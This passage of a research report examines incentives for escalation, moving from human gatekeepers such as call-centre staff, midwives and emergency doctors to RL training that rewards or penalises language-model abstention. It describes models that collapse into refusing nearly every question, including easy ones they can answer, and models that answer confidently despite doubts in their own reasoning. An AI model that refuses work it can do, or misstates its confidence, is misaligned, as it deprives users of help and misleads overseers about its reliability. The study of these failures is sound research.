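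A gatekeeper who gets a bonus only for volume earns most by referring everyone. A bonus per solved problem in effect rewards a low referral rate, so the gatekeeper earns most by attempting everything, including hard problems that the firm would rather they refer. With both bonuses, the gatekeeper earns most by doing what the firm wants. Shumsky and Pinker likewise showed, in their more general model, that bonuses based only on referral rates do not always produce the best result and that the firm may also need a bonus for volume.

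The volume bonus gives the gatekeeper a reason to refer hard problems, because time spent on them could have gone to the next customer. If the gatekeeper earns $4 per solved problem, the bonus per customer has to be between $1.20 and $3.60. Below that range the gatekeeper attempts every problem, and above it the gatekeeper refers every problem.

Gatekeepers also differ in ability. Suppose a more skilled colleague solves 80% of the hard problems. She should attempt everything, and only 15% of her customers should reach a specialist. Under the same pair of bonuses, she earns $32.40 an hour if she does this and $30.40 if she refers the hard problems, so one contract gives both employees the right incentive. Shumsky and Pinker proved that a firm may be able to give each type of gatekeeper the right incentive with a single contract, or by offering two and letting each type choose. A common referral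 target can't do this, because the right rates here are 55% and 15%. An operator that keeps its old escalation target after upgrading its agent to a better model makes the same mistake of applying one target to different levels of ability.

### A bank that discouraged transfers

*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes how a mid-sized US bank with about 3 million customers tried to change its call-centre employees' referral rates. The centre's managers noticed that on calls about access to online banking, some employees transferred 3.8% of customers and others 36.9%. In April 2018 they introduced a scorecard that affected bonuses and shift assignments. It was meant to encourage employees to transfer time-consuming problems quickly and to discourage them from transferring short ones.

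The median transfer rate on these calls fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after. Rates fell substantially across most of the range, but not above the 85th percentile. This is fairly direct evidence that a target can change how often people escalate, but there was no control group, so something else may have contributed. We also can't tell from the transfer rates whether employees gave up needless transfers or necessary ones.

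To study penalties separately, Hathaway and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 273 people acted as support staff. The first attempt at a request succeeded half the time, and a second attempt always succeeded. After a failed first attempt, participants chose between making the second attempt and transferring the customer. They earned 100 points per solved request, and some of them lost 10 points per transfer.

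The researchers adjusted the length of the second attempt to compare groups with equally good reasons to transfer. In one comparison, always transferring earned 12.5% more per unit of time than always continuing, with or without the penalty. People transferred 65% of the time without the penalty and 55% with it. Across the whole experiment, the penalty lowered transfers by an estimated 14 percentage points beyond its monetary effect when the two choices paid equally, but by only two points when transferring paid about 25% more. People seem to overreact to a penalty mainly when the choices pay similar amounts, which is also when a wrong choice loses the least money.

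### The unmeasured part of the job

A call centre can count an employee's transfers more easily than it can measure how carefully the employee decides whether to transfer a call. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that an employer deciding how much to pay for easily measured work should take into account the work that is hard to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

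Their starkest result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The job is worthless if the contractor gives no attention to the unmeasured part.
- The contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.
- The contractor finds an hour of either kind of work equally tiring.

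A contractor on a fixed fee doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on punctuality earns more than an hour on detail, so the contractor moves every hour to punctuality and the owner gets a job that is on time but worthless. The best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The more general formula is less drastic. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for a unit of measured effort is:

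value of the measured effort − d × value of a unit of unmeasured effort

Here d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose closing claims is worth $5 per unit of effort to a shop, checking them carefully is worth $8, and each unit of effort spent on closing displaces half a unit of checking. The best bonus for closing is then $5 minus half of $8, or $1 per unit. If each unit displaces three quarters of a unit of checking, the best bonus is −$1, and the shop should slightly discourage closing claims. If the two kinds of work help each other, d is negative and the bonus should be above $5. Whether a containment target does harm therefore depends partly on whether keeping more cases makes the worker less careful, which can't be determined from the theory.

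Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. An operator could have one system settle claims and another, with no containment target, decide which claims go to a person.

### Crying wolf

Penalties can also produce too many referrals. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. They risk heavy fines if they miss money laundering, but they aren't fined for false alarms. Takáts (2006) modelled the effect of increasing these fines in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*.

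In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the money is dirty. The bank then decides whether to file a report, also at a cost. The government investigates reported and unreported transactions with different intensity, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report. The report is brief, so the government can't tell from it how strong the bank's suspicion is.

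Suppose 100 of 1,000 transactions involve money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal flags 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only those 180, half of its reports are correct. If it reports everything, 10% are correct, the same rate investigators would expect from choosing transactions at random.

What the bank does depends on the size of the fine. Say monitoring costs $36 per transaction, a report costs $50, and the government uncovers the truth about 2% of unreported transactions. At those rates:

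- Below about $25,000, the bank saves money by not monitoring.
- Between $25,000 and $205,000, the bank monitors and reports only what its signal flags.
- Above $205,000, the bank reports everything, because even an innocent-looking transaction has about a 1.2% chance of being laundering.

Takáts proved that when fines are so high that banks report everything, the government prosecutes no more laundering than when banks report nothing. Society is worse off because it has also paid for the monitoring and the reports. The highest fine that avoids this outcome falls as the government investigates more. Takáts therefore argued that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful and the government investigates more, which is the opposite of what most legislators would do.

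Another remedy is to charge a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee doubles the upper limit on fines that work to $410,000 and raises the lower limit only to $30,000, so a wider range of fines works. The same reasoning supports a small penalty for each escalation when an AI agent would otherwise lose nothing by an unnecessary handover. Unlike the banks in the model, an agent can attach its reasons and its confidence to each case. If the confidence is informative, reviewers can start with the most doubtful cases, and the extra escalations do less harm.

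In the United States, total fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports filed by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined. The government's financial crime agency complained that banks were filing reports regardless of suspicion to protect themselves. This evidence is only suggestive, because national totals can't separate the effect of fines from everything else that changed after the attacks of September 2001.

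A better-designed study of Italian banks found less cause for concern. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure produces useful reports and only excessive pressure ruins them. A rise in reports after a penalty therefore doesn't by itself prove that banks are crying wolf.

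### Midwives and workload

Gatekeepers' referral rates can change without any financial incentive. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2016) studied 16,355 births between 2008 and 2013 at a large British teaching hospital. Midwives there earned a fixed salary. They managed most births themselves and called in a doctor for a caesarean section or a delivery with instruments. The researchers compared births at different workloads, adjusting for the mother's medical condition and other factors.

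They estimated the effect of going from a very quiet period, with 0.39 patients per midwife, to a very busy one, with 1.90. Among women whose labour was induced, who tend to have more complex needs, the share with a doctor-led delivery rose from 37.1% to 42.3%. Among women whose labour started naturally, it fell from 39.6% to 35.8%, mainly because busy midwives arranged fewer epidurals, a form of pain relief that takes a lot of staff time and makes a doctor-led delivery more likely. The epidural rate in this group dropped from 32.0% to 22.8%.

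Workload had no detectable effect on the referral rate for all the women together because the two changes cancelled out. A manager watching only the total would have seen no change, although care had changed for both groups. The same could happen to an agent's escalation rate after an operator changes a target, so operators should break the rate down by type of case.

The doctors' availability mattered too. The probability of a doctor-led delivery was about ten percentage points lower when one more patient was in the operating theatre at the time of birth. This resembles the effect of the shadow price in the last section, where fewer cases are escalated when specialists are scarce. But midwives also referred more of their complex cases when they were busy, even though a midwife's workload doesn't change whether a patient needs a doctor. Freeman and colleagues think some of those deliveries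 were overtreatment, though they did not judge the referrals individually.

### Emergency doctors and a four-hour target

A later study, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes's *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow* (2020), examines errors in more than 300,000 visits by adults to a British emergency department between 2006 and 2013. Doctors there decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The researchers estimated that 4.34% of visits ended in an unnecessary admission and 0.71% in a wrongful discharge.

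The doctors worked under a government target that required 95% of patients to leave the department within four hours. During the study, the hospital could lose £200 for each breach in a month when it missed the target. When the department was crowded, patients waited longer for a doctor, which left the doctor less time to decide. Doctors who lack time to be sure have reason to admit, and one at the hospital said, "No one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to the hospital." The researchers estimated that, in a department that had to admit or discharge everyone itself, severe crowding would raise unnecessary admissions by 27% and reduce wrongful discharges by 17%.

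As a third option, the hospital's doctors could send uncertain cases to a small decision unit, where a senior doctor oversaw up to 24 hours of further tests. About 10% of patients went there. Without the unit, Freeman and colleagues estimated, unnecessary admissions would have risen from 4.34% to 4.96% and wrongful discharges from 0.71% to 0.92%. The unit helped most with the patients at highest risk of a needless admission, cutting that risk from 14.0% to 4.8%, and did nothing for clear-cut cases. Filling it with randomly chosen patients would have made it less than half as effective.

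A transfer to the unit also stopped the four-hour clock. Two thirds of the transfers happened in the last 30 minutes before the limit, and the doctor in charge occasionally used the unit to free up space. So the target affected when patients moved, though many of them benefited. Each transfer required a senior doctor's agreement, admission paperwork and about 45 minutes of a nurse's time, which probably limited abuse much as a reporting fee would. An operator that lets an agent send doubtful cases to a slower, more thorough system should decide whether those transfers count towards the escalation target, because excluding them will improve the agent's figures.

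Neither hospital study can show what would happen if an employer paid clinicians to refer less. The midwives were not paid to do so, and the emergency doctors had a target for time rather than referrals.

### From employees to AI agents

*Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, treats AI chatbots and human staff as gatekeepers within one framework. An AI agent earns no wage, but its training reward can serve as one, and so can the contract between its supplier and its operator. A supplier that charges per resolution is like a gatekeeper who gets a bonus only for solved problems. Concern for its reputation may not stop it from keeping too many cases. *Strategic Referrals among Experts* (2025) finds that reputation is generally not enough to prevent this among human experts, because the fee for keeping an unsuitable case outweighs the future business that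 a better record would bring.

Some of the human findings may not transfer to agents, which don't get tired or fear lawsuits. Only tests on models can show whether they overreact to penalties as people do. The employer's ignorance is also less of a problem with agents. Unlike a manager of midwives, an operator can run the same agent on a thousand old claims with known answers, change one instruction and run it again.

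*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper, models when an algorithm should take over the referral decision from a person. A human gatekeeper picks up cues in conversation that never reach the company's data, but may also distort decisions for personal gain. In the model, switching to an algorithm removes the distortion but loses the cues. When the cues matter little, the algorithm is better if the distortion exceeds the standard deviation of what the cues would have revealed about a case's complexity. A language model agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of this comparison, because it can pick up some of the cues by talking to the customer, and a reward for keeping cases can distort its decisions much as a bonus distorts an employee's.

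The biggest difference between human gatekeepers and AI agents is probably time. The volume bonus restrained the human gatekeeper because each attempt delayed the next customer. An agent that can hold any number of conversations at once faces no such delay, so the same pair of bonuses would favour attempting everything. Its developer has to penalise failed attempts instead. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 4 for a solved problem, a penalty of 6 for a failed attempt and nothing for a referral. If p is the probability of solving the problem, attempting it is better than referring it only when 4p > 6 × (1 − p), or p > 0.6, which is the support line's threshold. The penalty only works if somebody records the failures, including those where the customer gave up.

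## Training experiments that reward or penalise abstaining

Researchers have trained language models with rewards much like the support agent's in the last example. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how training pressure changes a model's willingness to decline a decision, but most of them concern abstention rather than escalation. The model answers a trivia question, a maths problem or a logic puzzle, or it replies "I don't know" and the exchange ends. Nobody takes over the question, and the reward doesn't account for anyone's time.

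### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers usually reward and penalise a language model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a checker grades each attempt. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly then earns 0.1 on average from a guess and 0 from "I don't know", so it should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), they proposed penalising errors, giving abstentions partial or zero credit, and telling the model what is at stake.

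Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of answers, say eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, errors and abstentions get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from a group that contains only those. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions get the same negative advantage as the errors, so training can only make abstaining rarer.

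*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied right-or-wrong training to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using questions that people had typed into Google. Before training, the model got 23.0% right and 44.5% wrong and abstained on the rest. Afterwards, it got 37.0% right and 63.0% wrong and never abstained. In *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), right-or-wrong training cut the same model's abstentions from about 16% to under 1%, averaged over four sets of questions, while both correct and wrong answers increased.

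AbstentionBench (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain on 20 datasets, including questions that have a false premise or lack essential information. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li cite it among several studies in which reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers made models worse at abstaining. Some of those models gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their written reasoning.

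Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to change this behaviour with instructions alone. They told 11 leading models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the models abstained at any penalty, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. Some did respond to the penalties on harder material. GPT-4o's abstentions on graduate-level science questions rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with the largest. These models are now old, but in a more recent comparison in *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to abstain was still better than three much larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, at recognising questions with no known answer.

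### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual remedy is a three-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

A wrong-answer penalty (λ) of 1 gives a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 5 gives 83%, and a penalty of 20 gives 95%. This is Chow's rule on a different scale. An abstention scores 1 point below a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + λ points below it.

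Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1. In one set of tests, they gave documents to Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. After right-or-wrong training, it answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% wrongly, averaged over the four datasets. With the three-valued reward, it answered 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly. That is about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is an improvement if a wrong answer does any real harm. The results were less impressive when the model had little relevant knowledge. Qwen abstained on 91% of questions that needed several steps of reasoning when it had no documents.

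Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The copy trained with no penalty almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 got under 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. The researchers did not give the models the difficulty labels, so the models had learned something about their own limits.

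A larger model trained on competition mathematics showed a smoother trade-off. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues then tried to get the same range from a single model by stating the penalty in each prompt, but its abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points across the same penalties. An operator that buys one trained model may therefore have limited power to make it more cautious through instructions.

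The experiment also used abstentions as handovers, which brings it closer to escalation. The model with the highest penalty tried each problem first, and any problem it declined went to the model with the next highest. On the mathematics problems, the chain of five models got 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, using 1.58 attempts per problem on average. Without the last model, which had trained with no penalty, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered. The last model had answered most of the remaining problems wrongly, so an agent gains little from escalating its hardest cases to a model that guesses.

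### The abstention trap

In the puzzle experiment, the model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. The model with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only about 10% of them by step 300. Abstaining on nearly everything was far from the ideal policy, because even the hard puzzles had solutions and the model with no penalty solved most of the puzzles.

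Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the way GRPO scores each answer relative to others in its group. Early in training, a weak model often produces a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose six of eight answers are wrong, with a reward of −1, and two are abstentions, with a reward of 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of about +1.7. The model therefore learns to abstain before it has learned to answer. Once it abstains on everything, all the rewards in each group are equal and learning stops. In their tests, training with batches of 64 questions quickly led to 100% abstention, and larger batches made the problem less severe.

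Any reward for abstaining that is even slightly higher than the reward for a wrong answer gives abstention the same advantage in these groups. If the reward for abstaining were −0.9 instead of 0, the average would be −0.975 and the standard deviation 0.043, and the advantage would again be 1.7. A developer who offers only a small credit for "I don't know" may therefore see a very large increase in abstentions.

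### Why the pull back towards answering disappears

Developers usually discourage a model from changing too much during training by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's choices differ from those of the base model. Che and colleagues proved that when abstaining is one of the model's possible actions, this penalty can fail to keep the model answering, even if it used to answer most questions.

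Suppose the model first decides whether to answer. The probability that it answers is σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A v of 0 means a 50% chance of answering, and a very negative v means almost none. Let m be the average reward from answering, v₀ the base model's value of v, and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training changes v in proportion to:

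σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the reward, and the second is the effect of the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the base model. Both are multiplied by σ′(v), the slope of the logistic function, which equals σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)). This slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. So when the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the KL penalty has much effect.

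For example, suppose the penalty for errors is 4.5, which sets the ideal threshold at 82%. If the model would be right about a question 90% of the time, answering earns 0.45 on average. Suppose also that the base model answered 88% of the time and β is 0.01. If the model now answers half the time, the push towards answering is about 0.12. If it answers one time in 10,000, the push is about 0.00006, roughly 2,000 times weaker, even though answering still earns 0.45 on average.

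Under the formula, a model would keep answering questions it knows if every question had its own v, because each would settle close to Chow's threshold. But a model uses many of the same parameters for all questions, so training it to abstain on hard ones also pushes it to abstain on easy ones. Suppose half the questions are like the one above and the model gets the other half right only 20% of the time. Answering everything earns −1.475 per question, abstaining on everything earns 0, and the ideal policy of answering only the easy half earns 0.225. A developer watching the average reward would see it rise steadily as the model moved from answering everything to abstaining on everything.

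The collapse happens only if answering every question earns a negative reward on average, which depends on both the questions and the penalty. With a penalty of 1, answering everything in the same mix would earn +0.1, and Che and colleagues' mechanism would not apply. But the condition is not unusual. They cite a 2025 test of factual knowledge on which at least 33 of the leading models had a negative score with a penalty of 1. Llama also met the condition in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where it started by getting 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong.

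Che and colleagues tested the theory by training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions. They made the model begin each reply with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so that they could measure exactly how likely it was to answer. On 500 of the easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when they forced it to answer.

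The researchers then repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the silence. The pattern appeared in all three runs. In a single run, a larger model also collapsed within ten steps, stayed silent for about 6,000 more, and then recovered. So the collapse may not be permanent, but few developers would wait that long. The researchers built the question mix to meet their condition, and they didn't test refusals in the model's own words.

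### How the intended threshold becomes 50%

GRPO causes another problem when a model seldom answers. If a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions, each with a reward of 0, and one correct answer, the answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.6. If the answer is wrong and the penalty is 4.5, the average reward is −0.56, the standard deviation is 1.49, and the advantage is −2.6. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. A wrong answer therefore discourages answering as much as a correct one encourages it, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

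A developer who sets the penalty at 4.5 wants the model to answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. Che and colleagues point out that training will instead encourage answers that are between 50% and 82% likely to be right, which the penalty was meant to prevent. Once answers become more common, the penalty takes effect again and pushes the model back towards abstaining. The answer rate on these questions settles at a level that depends on the group size, a technical setting unrelated to how serious an error is.

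This helps explain why other experiments had better results. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, for which 50% is the correct threshold anyway. Mohamadi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their larger penalties kept their intended size.

### Can developers choose the abstention rate?

A developer could try to reach a target abstention rate by changing r, the reward for abstaining, while a correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, so raising r in small steps should raise the abstention rate gradually.

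*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the reward for abstaining, r, did not steadily reduce the share of questions a model answered. At r = −1, where an abstention is as bad as an error, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question. At −0.9 that share dropped abruptly, although the ideal threshold, the confidence above which the model should answer, was only 5%. Further increases made little difference. On general trivia, the model answered 73.9% of questions at r = −0.5, 72.7% at 0 and 72.7% at 0.5, while the ideal threshold rose from 25% to 75%. Across three models and three datasets, the share answered varied by less than 5 percentage points over these rewards in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. The abrupt drop at −0.9 would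 be expected if GRPO gives abstentions the same advantage whatever their exact reward.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) reported much better control. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Ideal threshold | Qwen-3-4B abstains | Granite-3.3-2B abstains |
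| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 6.5% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 41% | 100% |

Qwen behaved much as the theory predicts. It never abstained at the 25% threshold, which a random guess among four options would meet, and it abstained gradually more often as the threshold rose. Granite, the weaker model, went from abstaining 7% of the time to 78% from one setting to the next, so none of the four settings would have suited a developer who wanted it to abstain 20% of the time. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain differences of a few percentage points, but not Granite's jump.

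The models' starting ability probably explains part of the difference. Qwen began with 65% of the exam questions right, so many of its groups contained correct answers for abstentions to compete with. Granite began with 45%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *To Answer or to Abstain*, where they trained agents to search Wikipedia over several steps before answering or refusing. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent trained from scratch refused 1.7% of questions and got 49% right when refusing earned nothing, but it refused 99.9% when refusing earned 0.05. Agents that had first learned from 5,000 examples of good searches responded gradually, refusing 24% of questions at a reward of 0.2 and 44% at 0.8.

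But a weak start can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues' models were fairly good at general trivia and their coverage still hardly changed. Abstention may also be easier to control on multiple-choice questions, where the model can choose "I don't know" as readily as any other option. When Jha and colleagues used open-ended mathematics problems, Granite initially abstained on 0.03% of them, and a reward of −0.25 had no effect because there were almost no abstentions to reward. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so developers can't yet predict whether a particular model will respond smoothly.

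This uncertainty matters more for escalation than for trivia, because an escalation should usually earn more than zero. In the earlier example, the reviewer was right 90% of the time and the threshold for acting alone was 80%, which corresponds to a reward of 0.6 on this scale. Granite stopped answering altogether at a much lower reward.

### Rewards that depend on difficulty

Developers can reward the quality of a model's questions, as in HiL-Bench, or fine-tune it to reason about costs. They can also make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. Gao and colleagues give an abstention a reward of 1 if every other answer sampled for the same question was wrong or also an abstention, and −1 if any was correct. Under this rule, a model that always abstained would earn 1 every time, so they begin by grading half the questions simply as right or wrong.

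With Llama on the Google questions, this produced 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong answers, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed three-valued reward. The new method added 7.8 points of correct answers and 5.2 points of wrong ones, so it is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. For Qwen, the break-even ratio was about 0.75, so the fixed reward was better even if right and wrong answers counted equally. Gao and colleagues report a clear improvement on their own combined score, but an operator for whom errors are serious should prefer the more cautious model.

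The rule for judging difficulty is also rather generous. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, so the rule can penalise abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong. In a separate test, where the first stage used right-or-wrong grading on all the questions, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

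Pan and colleagues compute the advantages as usual, then add 1 − 2s to each abstention's advantage, where s is the share of attempted answers that are correct. This encourages abstaining when most attempts fail and discourages it when most succeed. The method did better than the fixed reward on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, and each result came from a single short training run.

The search-agent experiment is the most relevant to escalation targets because its remedy includes a target refusal rate. Zhang, Fan and colleagues estimate how likely the agent is to answer each question correctly, then set a higher reward for refusing the harder ones. They also calculate an expected refusal rate for each batch of questions and change the reward when the agent departs from it. For example, if the expected rate is 20% and the agent refuses 60% of the batch, a refusal that would normally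 earn 0.3 earns −0.35 instead. A wrong answer earns 0, so the agent does better by guessing on that question than by refusing, even if it doesn't know the answer.

Unlike a fixed quota, this target changes with the difficulty of the batch, and it prevented the collapse. A single setting could move the pretrained agent's refusal rate between about 1% and 38%. Judgement improved more modestly. With a fixed reward, the agent refused 23.9% of questions and got 64.9% of its answers right, compared with 22.5% and 66.4% with the adaptive reward.

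### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues avoid the trap by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, between 0 and 1. Training scores the report with the Brier rule:

1 − (y − c)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. If the model is right with probability q, the average score changes with c at a rate of 2(q − c). This rate is zero only when the model reports its confidence honestly, with c equal to q, so there is no other confidence level where training could get stuck. After training, the operator chooses a threshold and withholds any answer whose confidence is below it.

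Under the Brier rule alone, a model could improve its score by getting worse at hard questions. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence scores 0.76 on average, while one that is right 10% of the time and reports 10% confidence scores 0.91. Che and colleagues add a reward for correct answers, which has to be greater than 1. With a reward of 2, the better model scores 1.56 and the worse one 1.11.

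They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mix of questions that had previously led it to stop answering. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, and the researchers didn't test whether the model could state its confidence reliably in words. Mohamadi and colleagues did use stated confidence, with a similar training method and a threshold, and found that training the model to abstain scored higher on mathematics problems whenever errors were penalised. The two results may differ because the groups obtained the confidence differently, but neither shows which approach is better.

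### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose an even simpler way to divide the work. They train the model with ordinary right-or-wrong grading, then use a separate selector to withhold doubtful answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 cut-off for image classifiers took the same approach, but here the selector is applied to a language model that training has already made better at answering.

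To compare this fairly with abstention training, they matched coverage, the share of questions a system answers. A model that answers 5% of questions will naturally make fewer errors than one that answers 80%, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. For each model trained to abstain, they set the selector's threshold to give the same coverage, then compared the error rates among the answers. The table shows averages over three models and three trivia datasets, with a probe as the selector.

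| Abstention training method | Error rate of that method | Original model with selector | Accuracy-trained model with selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on "I am sure" and "I am unsure" labels | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| Three-valued reward with 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| Reward for abstaining that adapts during training | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards had the lowest average error rate in each comparison. Across three versions of the three-valued reward, however, its average lead over that reward was only 1.5 percentage points, and it did better in 17 of 27 individual comparisons. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, where the gap was 5 points. On the other two models, the three-valued reward was slightly better on average.

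The researchers also worked out why abstention training had looked so good in earlier studies. They checked how the original model would have answered the questions on which the trained model abstained, and about 84% of those answers would have been wrong. A selector that asked the original model each question ten more times and measured how much the answers disagreed did just as well, at 85%. Abstention training had mostly helped by making the model better at answering, which ordinary accuracy training can also do.

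An operator with a separate selector can change the abstention rate quickly by adjusting a threshold, while an operator with a model trained to abstain has to retrain it and may not get the rate it wanted. But the selector also needs maintenance. Accuracy training often made Llama's own confidence signals less informative, and the probe kept working because the researchers refitted it on graded answers after training. An operator that updates its agent would have to refit its selector too, using correct answers for a sample of cases, including some that the agent would normally escalate.

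A selector for an agent also has to intervene before the agent does something irreversible. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to estimate, after every token, whether the model's final answer would be right, and stopped the model when the estimate fell below a chosen threshold. On olympiad mathematics problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 16% without stopping to 64% on the remaining answers when the threshold stopped 90% of attempts. The best existing method they tested reached 34% at the same rate. Stopping a model halfway through a proof does no harm, but if a refund agent stops after paying the customer and before cancelling the replacement order, somebody else has to cancel it.

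## Measurements of whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

A selector like the one in the last section needs graded answers to learn from. Many operators have none when they first deploy a model, so they rely on its stated confidence or let it decide when to escalate. Researchers have tested both approaches and found that most models are overconfident and that models differ widely in how confident they have to be before they act without escalating.

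### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A reliability diagram groups cases by stated confidence, usually into ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the average confidence. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The Brier score, which doesn't need bins, is the average of (p − y)², the squared error in the last section's Brier rule, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score.

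Ranking is the separate skill of giving mistakes lower confidence than correct answers, regardless of the actual confidence values. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

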